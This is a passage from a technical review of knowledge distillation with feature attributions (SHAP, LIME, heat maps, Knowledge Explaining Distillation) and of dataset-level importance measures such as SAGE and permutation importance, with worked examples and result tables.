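The experiment with human translations included a control in which students received random or nearly diagonal maps. Both lowered BLEU by about 2 to 4 points, so the real maps helped because of their content. But random maps contain no information about the teacher's workings or the answer, so this control cannot show which of the two kinds of information helped. A better control would use maps from a simple word-alignment program that has access to the translation but not to the teacher. If those maps helped as much, the gains would be due to the maps leaking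 the answer.

The ranking may reflect the leak too. Attention ranked highest, along with value zeroing, which measures how much the network's internal state changes when a token's content is zeroed out. GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP-style values by averaging gradients over random baselines, ranked last.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict each method's maps. Methods whose three most important source tokens were easier to predict gave the student larger gains, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that a student benefits from what it can imitate, which would support the statistical reading for the methods that did badly. But the separate network received both the source sentence and its translation, and maps that are easy to predict from the translation may also be the ones that reveal most about it.

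### Which attributions helped, and when

The table compares the five studies. The gain is the difference from the same kind of student without attributions. For Nourbakhsh and colleagues, it is the range of the best results when the student had to reproduce the teacher's translations.

| Study | Explanation | Student | Training data | Map at test | Random control | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
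| Pruthi and colleagues | LIME, gradient methods, attention | BERT-base | 1,000 reviews | no | yes | −0.2 to 2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | one-step integrated gradients | smaller BERT | full GLUE training sets | no | no | 1.0 |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 18-layer image network | 50 images per class to all of ImageNet | no | no | 5.1 down to 0.0 |
| Hernandez and colleagues | integrated gradients laid over images | small image network | 40,000 to 50,000 images | no | no | 0.4 to 0.6 |
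| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | eight methods | translation network | 220,000 sentence pairs | yes | yes | 20.9 to 29.6 BLEU |

In experiments where student models had no attribution maps at test time, attributions helped most when there was little training data. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found this for two kinds of network, and Pruthi and colleagues for question answering. This finding counts against the statistical reading, as do Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient-matching results.

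The pattern has exceptions. On film reviews, the BERT-base student gained slightly more from attention with 2,000 reviews (2.6 points) than with 1,000 (2.4). Multitask learning can also need a minimum amount of data, because the student first has to learn to predict the highlights. When Pruthi and colleagues used human highlights, multitask learning did not improve results with 600 reviews but improved them by 1.4 points with 1,200.

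The type of explanation also mattered. Integrated gradients and attention helped on film reviews, but LIME did not. All three methods are per-sample, so being specific to one sample cannot fully explain LIME's failure. None of the five studies trained a student on ordinary SHAP values, and GradientSHAP appeared only in the translation study, where the leak makes its score hard to interpret.

The students also had easier targets than raw SHAP values. Pruthi and colleagues kept only a list of tokens, and Wu and colleagues removed the signs and the overall size. Removing the signs makes the toy teacher's conflicting values of +1 and −1 identical, but values of the same sign can still conflict, such as 0.125 and 0.375 for the teacher that outputs 1 if at least one of its features is 1. The experiments show that students can learn from simplified attributions. A student that had to reproduce every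 sign and size might need more data.

### Whether ordinary distillation passes on attributions

An explanation term is worth adding only if plain distillation leaves the student's attributions different from its teacher's. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite earlier work by Ojha, Li and Lee in which plain distillation brought students' Grad-CAM maps closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained network. Their own results suggest the transfer is only partial.

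One experiment started with a B-cos teacher trained to keep its explanations inside the boxes that people had drawn around objects. The teacher scored 75.7 on this measure, and a student trained without a teacher scored 50.0. Plain distillation raised the student's score to 60.1, about 40% of the way to the teacher's. Training the student to match the teacher's explanations raised it to 71.1, about 80% of the way. This student was also better at naming the objects, with an F1 score of 67.6, compared with 60.1 under plain distillation.

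Czufarow and Babin found less transfer. They varied temperature and weight for one pair of networks, and also distilled three large teachers into four kinds of small student. They measured how much of a heat map fell inside human-drawn outlines of the objects. This differs from similarity to the teacher's maps, since two maps can both stay inside the outline but highlight different parts of the object.

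Their results for one student, the 34-layer network ResNet-34, suggest that the choice of teacher hardly mattered. The table shows the share of each fine-grained heat map that fell inside the outlines. Without distillation, the student's share was 22.8%.

| Teacher | Teacher's own share | Student's share after distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 33.9% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 4.5% | 18.7% |
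| ViT-L | 3.2% | 18.3% |

The teachers' scores differ by a factor of ten, but the students' final scores were almost the same. With ResNet-152, the student's score moved away from its teacher's. The students started from networks already trained on ImageNet and trained for 15 more epochs (passes through the data), so the extra training may have caused the drop in their scores.

One student, unlike the others, scored nearly the same as its teacher on all four heat-map measures. It was a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it learned from the large transformer ViT-L. However, similar scores do not prove that the maps themselves were similar.

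The results for coarse Grad-CAM maps are less reliable because the paper gives two different baselines for ResNet-34 without distillation. In one table 6.3% of the map falls inside the outlines, and in another 9.15%. After distillation from ResNet-152, the student scored 8.3% in the first table and 8.2% in the second, at a temperature of 4 and equal weights. These nearly identical scores are a 32% improvement in one table and a 10% loss in the other. ResNet-34's fine-grained scores fall with both baselines, so this problem doesn't affect that result.

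Other training targets may bring a student's attributions closer to the teacher's without an explanation term. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, study students that need only some of the teacher's classes. At each layer, their method, SubDistill, looks for the directions in the teacher's activations that contribute most to the gap between its top class and the runner-up. The student then has to match the teacher only along those directions:

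layer loss = average of ‖ V·(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ·(a_T − μ_T) ‖²

Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages. The columns of U are the chosen directions. The matrix V can rotate or reflect the student's activations but cannot stretch them, so the student has to learn the right pattern itself.

Chormai and colleagues report that their student models were more accurate than those trained with existing layer-matching methods, and that the students' pixel-level heat maps were closer to the teacher's. The method uses attribution before it trains the student, when it combines the teacher's responses to many samples to choose the directions in U. These directions then stay the same for every sample, and the student is never trained to match a heat map.

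## Teachers built to give the same explanation for the same features

Chowdhury and colleagues address the one-to-many problem with Knowledge Explaining Distillation (KED). Its teacher has a separate part for each group of features, or superfeature, so the same values in a group always get the same explanation.

### A sum with one term per group

Each of the teacher's M parts is a small network. Part m outputs a probability pₘ(y) for every class y from group m alone. The teacher then computes a total score for each class:

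z(y) = log p₁(y) + … + log p_M(y) − (M − 1) · log π(y)

A final softmax turns the total scores into the prediction. Here π(y) is the prior, the probability of class y before any features are known. Each part's probability already includes the prior, so the last term keeps the prior from counting more than once.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers default, and the teacher has one part for income and one for credit history. For one applicant, the income part gives a default probability of 0.3 and the credit-history part gives 0.2. Both are above the prior of 0.1, so the combined risk should be even higher. The formula gives default a weight of 0.3 · 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.6 and repayment a weight of 0.7 · 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.62, so the predicted risk is 49%. Without the last term, it would be just under 10%, lower than either part's estimate.

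In the proof by Chowdhury and colleagues that each part's contribution, log pₘ(y), is a Shapley value, the players are the groups, and a set S of groups has the value

v(S) = (sum of log pₘ(y) over the groups in S) − (M − 1) · log π(y)

Adding group m to any set of groups changes v by log pₘ(y), so the average change over all orders is also log pₘ(y). The same proof works for any model that adds up separate terms, so it is no evidence that the groups are well chosen or that the predictions are right.

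KED's game leaves out an absent group's term, whereas SHAP fills in the group from background data. For the total score, SHAP would give group m the value log pₘ(y) minus its average over the background data. If the income part output 0.1 for every applicant, SHAP would give it 0, but KED's game would give it log 0.1, or about −2.3. This difference is the same for every sample, so it hardly matters for training a student.

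The explanations are consistent for the scores but not for the final probabilities. For example, raising the income part's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the predicted risk from 20% to 49% if the credit-history part's estimate is 0.2, but only from 90% to 97% if it is 0.9.

### When the sum gives the right prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that the groups are independent. What it needs is independence given the class: among samples of the same class, knowing one group must not help to predict another. Bayes' rule then gives

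p(y | x) ∝ π(y) · Π p(xₘ | y) ∝ π(y) · Π [ p(y | xₘ) / π(y) ]

where ∝ means "proportional to", xₘ is the content of group m, and Π multiplies over the groups. The logarithm of the last expression is the total score. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (2013) derives a product rule with no correction for the prior, which requires the same condition and also equally common classes.

Exclusive-or shows why plain independence is not enough. Suppose two features are each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The features are independent, but within class 1, either feature determines the other. Each feature alone leaves the class at 50:50, so correct parts would output ½ for every input, and so would the teacher.

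Parts trained together cannot solve the problem either. The margin, which is the total score for class 1 minus the total score for class 0, should be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But when each part receives only one feature, the margins at the first two inputs have the same sum as the margins at the other two, so the four margins cannot all have the right sign.

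The formula does not require plain independence either. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two groups each point to the correct class 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. The groups usually agree, so they are not independent. If both point to class 1, the formula correctly gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%.

### The student's three-part loss

The student has the same groups as the teacher but smaller parts. Its loss is

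loss = (1 − λ) · CE(y, g(x)) + λ(1 − μ) · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + λμ · τ² · (average over m of KL(pₘ ‖ qₘ))

The first two terms, from ordinary distillation, compare the student's predictions with the true labels and with the teacher's softened predictions. The third, the explanation term, compares the output pₘ of each teacher part with the output qₘ of the matching student part, both softened at a temperature τ. λ and μ both default to 0.7, which gives the three terms weights of 0.3, 0.21 and 0.49, apart from the temperature factors. Both temperatures default to 10. With only one group and equal temperatures, the explanation is the prediction, and the method reduces to ordinary distillation.

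Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a student with this structure can learn the groups' contributions from the teacher's predictions alone. If every combination of group contents can occur, the predictions determine each part's scores up to a constant for each class, which can move from one part to another without changing the sum. The explanation term can therefore add little when the student sees enough predictions. It should mainly reduce the number of samples the student needs.

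### Finding the groups

If nobody knows which features belong together, Chowdhury and colleagues look for groups in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary black-box teacher.
2. For 1,000 random training samples, calculate the second derivatives of the log-probability of each class with respect to every pair of features. The table of these derivatives is the Hessian.
3. Add them up over the classes, average over the samples, and take absolute values.
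4. Draw a graph with one point per feature, and use these numbers as the strengths of the links.
5. Run the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities, sets of points with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. A resolution setting controls how many it finds.

The second derivative with respect to two features measures how much the effect of one changes as the other changes. In a sum with one term per group, it is zero for any two features in different groups. For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, it is 2 for features 2 and 3 and zero for every other pair, so the algorithm would group features 2 and 3 and leave feature 1 by itself.

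Averaging before taking absolute values can hide an interaction. Suppose the two exclusive-or features each take the value +1 or −1, and the black-box teacher's score for class 1 over class 0 is −k·x1·x2 for some large k. The second derivative for the pair, summed over both classes, has the same size at all four inputs but opposite signs when the features are equal and when they differ. It averages to zero, so the algorithm would find no link between the features, even though neither is useful without the other. Taking absolute values before averaging would avoid this.

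To test the algorithm, Chowdhury and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST to pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The task was to name both the digit and the clothing, which gives 100 possible combinations. The correct groups are the pixels of the digit and the pixels of the clothing. The algorithm does not use pixel positions, so it had to find these groups from the black-box teacher's behaviour.

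| Groups | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary distillation) | 82.55 | 76.31 |
| True groups | 85.83 | 82.82 |
| Detected groups | 85.31 | 81.89 |
| Random groups, first draw | 82.14 | 77.28 |
| Random groups, second draw | 82.06 | 76.57 |

Good groups clearly matter, since the detected groups gave the student 5.6 of the 6.5 points that it gained from the true ones, while random groups added 1.0 and 0.3. But the true groups also raised the accuracy of the teacher, which had no explanations to learn from, by 3.3 points. Part of the student's gain probably also comes from the grouping itself, since a network that keeps the digit and the clothing apart does not have to learn that they are unrelated. A student trained with the true groups but without the explanation term would separate the two effects, but the experiment does not include one.

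### Results on traffic data and simple images

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and Unicauca, a dataset of internet traffic where the task is to predict how sensitive a connection is to delay. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training samples | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | KED |
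| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicauca | 10,000 | 66.78 | 67.51 | 68.99 |
| Unicauca | 108,158 | 74.12 | 72.29 | 75.84 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.32 | 95.15 | 96.87 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 95.41 | 96.69 | 97.52 |
| FashionMNIST | 10,000 | 84.86 | 85.31 | 87.50 |
| FashionMNIST | 60,000 | 87.96 | 88.11 | 89.38 |

On MNIST, KED with 10,000 samples did slightly better than ordinary distillation with all 60,000. On the full Unicauca data, KED still improved performance, although ordinary distillation reduced it.

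The students have about the same number of parameters but different numbers of units. The ordinary MNIST student has two layers of 20 units. A student with four parts can have 18 units per layer in each part, or 72 per layer in total, by Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for matching parameter counts, because each unit connects only to the pixels of its own group. Some of KED's gain may come from this extra width.

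Their tests of the loss weights are better evidence for the explanation term, because the structure stays the same. They trained students at four values of λ on both Unicauca and MNIST. Raising μ from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves weight from the teacher's predictions to its explanations, improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 points on average. The two temperatures mattered more on Unicauca, where accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 70.5% depending on their values.

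Using eight groups instead of two also raised the Unicauca student's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.1%, although it made the teacher slightly less accurate. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, more groups give the student more explanation but prevent both models from using interactions between groups.

### Recombining samples

If a group's explanation depends only on that group, it stays valid when the group appears in a different sample. Suppose the toy teacher has feature 1 in one group and features 2 and 3 in another. The groups contribute 1 and 2 at (1, 1, 1), and −1 and −2 at (−1, 1, −1). Taking feature 1 from the first sample and the other two from the second gives (1, 1, −1). The contributions add up to 1 − 2 = −1, which is the teacher's output for this new sample.

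This does not work with SHAP values for single features. Features 1 and 2 each get a SHAP value of 1 at (1, 1, 1), and feature 3 gets −1 at (−1, 1, −1). Combining those feature values also gives (1, 1, −1), but the SHAP values add up to 1 instead of −1.

Chowdhury and colleagues use this property to create extra training data, which they call a chimeric set. With four groups, 2,000 samples give 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, combinations. They drew a million of these at random and continued training their students on them. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary distillation. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the extra training.

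| Dataset | Original samples | KED | Ordinary distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicauca | 2,000 | 63.61 → 65.51 | 60.56 → 59.03 |
| Unicauca | 8,000 | 69.37 → 71.10 | 66.22 → 61.19 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 95.23 → 96.26 | 91.38 → 92.69 |
| MNIST | 8,000 | 96.91 → 96.98 | 94.62 → 90.44 |
| FashionMNIST | 2,000 | 84.89 → 85.44 | 82.52 → 84.60 |
| FashionMNIST | 8,000 | 87.51 → 88.16 | 84.86 → 84.76 |

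Across all the sample sizes tested, the recombined samples helped KED in all 12 cases and ordinary distillation in 4 of 12. The proposed explanation is that each part of a KED student still receives only group contents from real samples, whereas an ordinary student receives whole inputs unlike any in the data and may forget what it learned from real ones. On FashionMNIST with 2,000 samples, however, ordinary distillation gained more than KED did.

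The extra training was also 25 times as long as the original training for a student with 2,000 samples, which made 2,000 parameter updates on the original samples and then 50,000 on the recombined ones. Training a student for as long on only the original samples would show how much of KED's gain comes from the recombination.

### Groups inside image networks

For photographs, Chowdhury and colleagues group feature maps instead of pixels. Each map is a grid that records where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Shared convolutional layers produce a stack of these maps, another layer enlarges the stack, and the network then cuts it into four slices, one for each part. Chowdhury and colleagues expect training to make the slices roughly independent.

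Each slice covers the whole picture, so each part's output can depend on any pixel. The same patch of pixels can therefore get different explanations in different pictures, as with LIME or SHAP. A part gives consistent explanations only for the contents of its slice, and the student has to learn its own slices.

The division of the prediction among the parts can also be fairly arbitrary, because very different parts can add up to the same total. In *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks*, Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot (2017) trained four branches, each of which received the whole image, only through the average of their raw scores. The combined network misclassified 22.6% of CIFAR-100 test images, but the branches alone misclassified 74.4% on average. KED's prediction also depends only on the sum of the parts' raw scores, because its final softmax cancels the scaling in each part's own softmax,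 and Chowdhury and colleagues describe no separate loss for the teacher's parts. A student that copies those parts may therefore be copying an arbitrary choice among many possible divisions.

KED's score depends heavily on where the network splits. With one pair of networks on CIFAR-10, KED scored 90.1% when the split came before the second of three stacks of convolutional layers. It scored 88.8% when only the final fully connected layers were separate, and 88.3% when the split came before the first stack. Ordinary distillation scored 88.7%, so a badly placed split removed KED's whole advantage.

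### How much the explanation term adds

On photographs, KED beat both ordinary distillation and the heat-map matching of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. To find the source of the gain, Chowdhury and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time, using a single teacher, WRN-28-4, a wide 28-layer network. The student was an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent from these tests and from their main experiments.

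| Student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 87.98 | 68.30 | 51.84 |
| Ordinary distillation | 88.68 | 69.66 | 52.47 |
| Ordinary distillation with heat-map matching | 88.93 | 69.78 | 53.06 |
| KED without the explanation term | 89.15 | 70.57 | 54.82 |
| KED without the teacher's predictions | 88.97 | 69.35 | 53.43 |
| Full KED | 89.38 | 71.36 | 54.94 |

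Subtracting the rows gives the contribution of each change, in percentage points:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting teacher and student into parts | 0.47 | 0.91 | 2.35 |
| Adding KED's explanation term | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Adding heat-map matching to ordinary distillation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

Most of KED's advantage comes from the architecture, which adds 1.2 points on average. KED's explanation term adds 0.4 points, about as much as heat-map matching, which adds 0.3. Chowdhury and colleagues compare full KED with heat-map matching, and so attribute the architecture's effect to KED's explanations.

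A more accurate teacher does not explain why the split architecture helps the student. On Tiny ImageNet, where the student gained most from the split, the split teacher was less accurate than the ordinary one (61.99% against 62.60%). The split may simply make a small network better. Without a teacher or explanations, Dutt and colleagues reached 17.6% error on CIFAR-100 by averaging the log-probabilities of four branches, compared with about 20% for a single network of similar size. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that KED is not an ensemble of this kind because each part processes a different superfeature, but in their image networks the slices come from the same shared layers and may overlap in content. They do not report results for a split student trained without a teacher, which would show how much the architecture contributes by itself.

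The comparison also uses full training sets, where heat maps help least. In the ImageNet experiments of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, the gain from heat maps over ordinary distillation disappeared when all the data was used. Heat maps still added 1.1 points to CRD, another distillation method, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal representations.

These differences are small compared with the likely effect of chance. Chowdhury and colleagues report 95% margins of 0.04 to 0.07 points from resampling the test set. But with 10,000 test images, the margin is about 0.6 points for an accuracy of 89% and 1.0 point for 55%. The reported margins are about 14 times too narrow, as one would expect if they averaged the accuracy over some 200 resampled test sets and reported the margin for that average.

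Comparing two students on the same images is more precise, because only images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the difference. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each makes an error. If the same holds for these students, chance differences between two equally good ones would mostly stay within 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on Tiny ImageNet. The true limits are somewhat lower, because two students sometimes disagree when both are wrong. Only the architecture's gain of 2.35 points on Tiny ImageNet clearly exceeds these limits.

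In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Two single runs would therefore typically differ by about 0.2 points, roughly what KED's explanation term added on that dataset. All three gains from the term are positive, but that would happen one time in eight even if the term had no effect.

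### What KED implies for the one-to-many argument

KED's results do not show that explanations of single predictions are useless for training a student. None of the experiments used LIME or SHAP values as targets. Heat maps, which are also specific to one picture, helped about as much as KED's explanations did. KED's image students also had to learn targets that depend on the whole picture, which a student cannot do according to the argument.

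The argument is stronger for the traffic data and the digits, where the groups consist of actual input features and KED avoids targets that a part of the student could not match. But SHAP values for the groups of KED's teacher would be equally consistent, so the benefit comes from using a teacher without interactions between groups, regardless of the explanation method.

A direct test would train the same grouped student twice, once on the outputs of KED's teacher and once on group Shapley values from a black-box teacher of equal accuracy. If the argument is right, the second student should do worse, and the difference should grow as the black-box teacher's interactions between groups get stronger.

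## What a dataset-level attribution would have to provide

KED gets consistent explanations by limiting which features the teacher can combine. If the teacher already exists and has no such limit, researchers can instead collect many per-sample attributions and look for patterns in them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) argues that this works because each attribution stays faithful to the model while the whole collection shows the model's general behaviour.

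The TreeExplainer algorithm calculates exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, fast enough to explain every sample in a dataset. "From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees" applies it to a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 people. In the paper's dependence plots, each dot is a person, its horizontal position is the value of one feature, and its vertical position is that feature's SHAP value. In the plot for systolic blood pressure, people with the same reading of 180 have different SHAP values, because high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more when it starts early in life. This one-to-many relation appears as vertical spread, and comparing the dots by age shows where the spread comes from.

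Lundberg and colleagues also calculate SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its interactions by giving each pair of features its own attribution. These values show, for example, that the difference in risk the model predicts between men and women is largest at age 60. TreeExplainer only works for tree-based models, and general methods are far slower. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that, for a kidney-disease dataset with 10,745 visits, general methods would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and over three years for interaction values.

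Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing people a few well-chosen LIME explanations. Each feature j gets an importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ| )

where wᵢⱼ is its coefficient in the explanation of sample i. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them. The method picks one sample at a time, always the one that adds the most coverage, and this reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

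"Why Should I Trust You?" tests its method of picking samples whose explanations together cover the important features. Simulated users had to choose between two random forests with nearly the same validation accuracy, one of which relied more on artificial features that were useless on the test data. They chose the better forest more often when they saw the picked samples than when they saw random ones, especially when they saw only a few. However, this task only required knowing which features a model uses. For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the simplified LIME explanation of (1, 1, 1) already contains all three features, so no second sample adds coverage. The method therefore does not favor (1, 1, −1) as the next sample, although it would show that the coefficient of feature 2 can change sign.

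### Six requirements for teaching

A student that is to learn a teacher from a dataset-level attribution needs more than a list of the features that matter. The attribution would have to meet six requirements:

1. The same inputs always get the same contribution. Otherwise, a part of the student that receives only those inputs has no function to learn.
2. The contributions add up to the prediction, even for combinations of feature values that did not occur together in the samples.
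3. The attribution gives the direction and shape of each effect as well as its size. A student that knows only that age matters cannot work out whether risk rises or falls with age.
4. Each interaction has its own term.
5. A zero means that a feature has no effect over a stated region of inputs, so a student can safely ignore it there.
6. A student can use the attribution in its loss or its architecture.

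Individual SHAP values fail the second requirement, as the comparison with KED's recombined samples showed.

### Importance scores

The most common dataset-level attributions give each feature a single score. Mean absolute SHAP averages the size of a feature's SHAP values over the data. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values, which breaks their link to everything else, and measures how much the model's error rises.

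Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a third score, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It applies Shapley's formula to the model's error instead of its output. The value of a set of features S is

v(S) = loss of the average prediction − loss when the model has only the features in S

A feature's SAGE value is how much adding that feature reduces the model's loss on average, when features are added in random order. Averaging SHAP values of the loss over all samples gives the same result, but Covert and colleagues found that this takes 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as their sampling method.

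SAGE and permutation importance normally measure error against the true labels. One can instead use the teacher's own outputs as the labels, to describe the teacher rather than its accuracy. With squared error and independent features, v(S) is then the variance of the teacher's average output given the features in S. For the toy teacher, v is 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 or 3 alone, and 4 for features 2 and 3 together. Feature 2 adds 4 if it comes after feature 3 and nothing if it comes before, so its SAGE value is 2.

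The table compares the toy teacher with three additive models. Each feature is again +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each model's own outputs serve as its labels.

| Model | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE | Permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 8, 8) |
| g = x1 + x2 + x3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| h = x1 + √2·x2 + √2·x3 | (1, 1.41, 1.41) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 4, 4) |
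| k = x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 4, 4) | (2, 8, 8) |

The toy teacher has the same mean absolute SHAP scores as the additive model g, the same SAGE scores as the additive model h, and the same permutation importance scores as the additive model k. Therefore, none of the three scores can reveal the interaction by itself.

The scores differ because they summarize the same component functions in different ways. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) points out that one decomposition underlies both permutation importance and interventional SHAP. In the toy teacher, the component 2·x2·x3 always has an absolute value of 2, and its variance is 4. Mean absolute SHAP gives features 2 and 3 half the absolute value each, SAGE gives them half the variance each, and permutation importance gives them twice the variance each.

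Using two scores together can sometimes show that a model isn't additive. If each feature has only the values +1 and −1, an additive model's SAGE values are the squares of its mean absolute SHAP values. This doesn't hold for features 2 and 3 of the toy teacher, so the toy teacher cannot be additive. But the test fails when features have more than two values. For example, a component function of an additive model that is 0 half of the time, +2 a quarter of the time, and −2 a quarter of the time has a mean absolute value of 1 and a variance of 2, the same scores as feature 2 of the toy teacher.

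The scores do not add up reliably for subsets of features either. The SAGE values of features 1 and 2 add up to 3 of the toy teacher's 5 units of variance, but together the two features account for only 1. Covert and colleagues tested this on five real datasets by retraining models on several thousand subsets of the features. The correlation between the models' performance and the total SAGE value of their features was above 0.95 on three datasets, 0.86 on a breast-cancer dataset and 0.49 on MNIST. The correlations for permutation importance were within 0.003 of those for SAGE on all five.

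These scores also give no direction. According to *φ-Table* (2025), SHAP values for a whole dataset are still usually reported as a ranking by size, with nothing about direction, uncertainty or stability. Averaging the signed values does not solve this. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two kinds of average to decide which parts of a dataset to keep. One uses absolute values and so loses the signs, while the other averages the signed values first, so a feature with mixed signs gets a low score. SHAP values measure differences from the average prediction, so every feature's signed average is 0 when features are independent and the background data match the samples.

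*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured what averaging loses by comparing how well SHAP values for single sentences and SHAP values averaged over a dataset predicted the effect of removing a feature. The features were patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's internal activity. Over 100 sentences, the single-sentence values better predicted both the size and the direction of the effect. When the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence, they were better only at predicting direction.

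### When a score of zero is misleading

Practitioners often discard features with small mean absolute SHAP values. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can be a mistake even when the score is exactly zero. In their example, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point. Interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values from different points, and many of these combinations are not on the ring. They chose the model's outputs for those combinations to make the SHAP values of feature 1 zero.

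A smaller example can be worked out by hand. Take the model x1 − 4·x1·x2 and data with only three different inputs:

| Input | Share of the data | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | ¼ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these data, the output always equals feature 1, but SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of zero. For the input (1, 0), if SHAP adds feature 1 first, it fills in feature 2 from the data and averages the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 1 and −3. The average output therefore moves from 0 to −1. If SHAP adds feature 1 second, the output moves from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel because SHAP includes the output at (1, 1), an input that never occurs in the data.

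A model's designer can also exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by also calculating SHAP values for the artificial inputs. They define the extended support as all combinations of feature values in which each value occurs somewhere in the data. In the small example, this adds (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and feature 1 has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1). They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support exactly when the model's output there does not depend on that feature.

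In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data separately before running Kernel SHAP and averaging the absolute values. In the small example, (1, 1) and (−1, 1) each make up an eighth of the shuffled data, and feature 1 gets a score of ½.

A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε, where d is the number of features. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for Kernel SHAP even if it approximates the true SHAP values badly.

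This bound is loose. A model that always outputs ½ has a mean squared error of at most ¼, so with 100 features the theorem adds nothing unless the score is below 0.000025. The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled data, so the error on real data could be larger. The remedy can also keep too many features, because it retains those that matter only for impossible inputs.

The other two scores, permutation importance and SAGE, handle the small example differently. If the teacher's own outputs are the labels, a permutation importance of zero means that changing the feature never changes the output, for any real values of the other features. Feature 1 gets a score of 3, so permutation importance detects it. But feature 2 gets 4, because shuffling it creates impossible inputs. SAGE as Covert and colleagues define it fills in missing features as observational SHAP does, which gives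 the correct scores of ½ and 0. Their practical algorithm fills them in as interventional SHAP does, which would give −½ and 1.

### Curves instead of scores

A curve for each feature can show the direction and shape of its effect. The classic version, partial dependence, sets one feature to a value z in every sample and plots the model's average output against z. For feature 2 of the toy teacher, the curve is flat at 0, as it would be for a feature the model ignores. The dependence plots of Lundberg and colleagues are more informative because they keep the individual values. For feature 2, they have dots at +1 and −1 at each of its two values, whereas for the additive model g all the dots fall on a single line. The plot shows that feature 2 interacts with another feature, but a reader has to compare the dots by their value of feature 3 to see that it is the one involved.

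A student can also learn the curves. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained an additive student on a neural network's outputs by minimizing

loss = average of [ F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − h_d(x_d) ]²

where F is the teacher, and the functions hᵢ are smooth curves or sets of small decision trees. The student is then the explanation. Each hᵢ gives the contribution of one feature over its whole range, and the same value always gets the same contribution. This method needs only the teacher's outputs on a training set.

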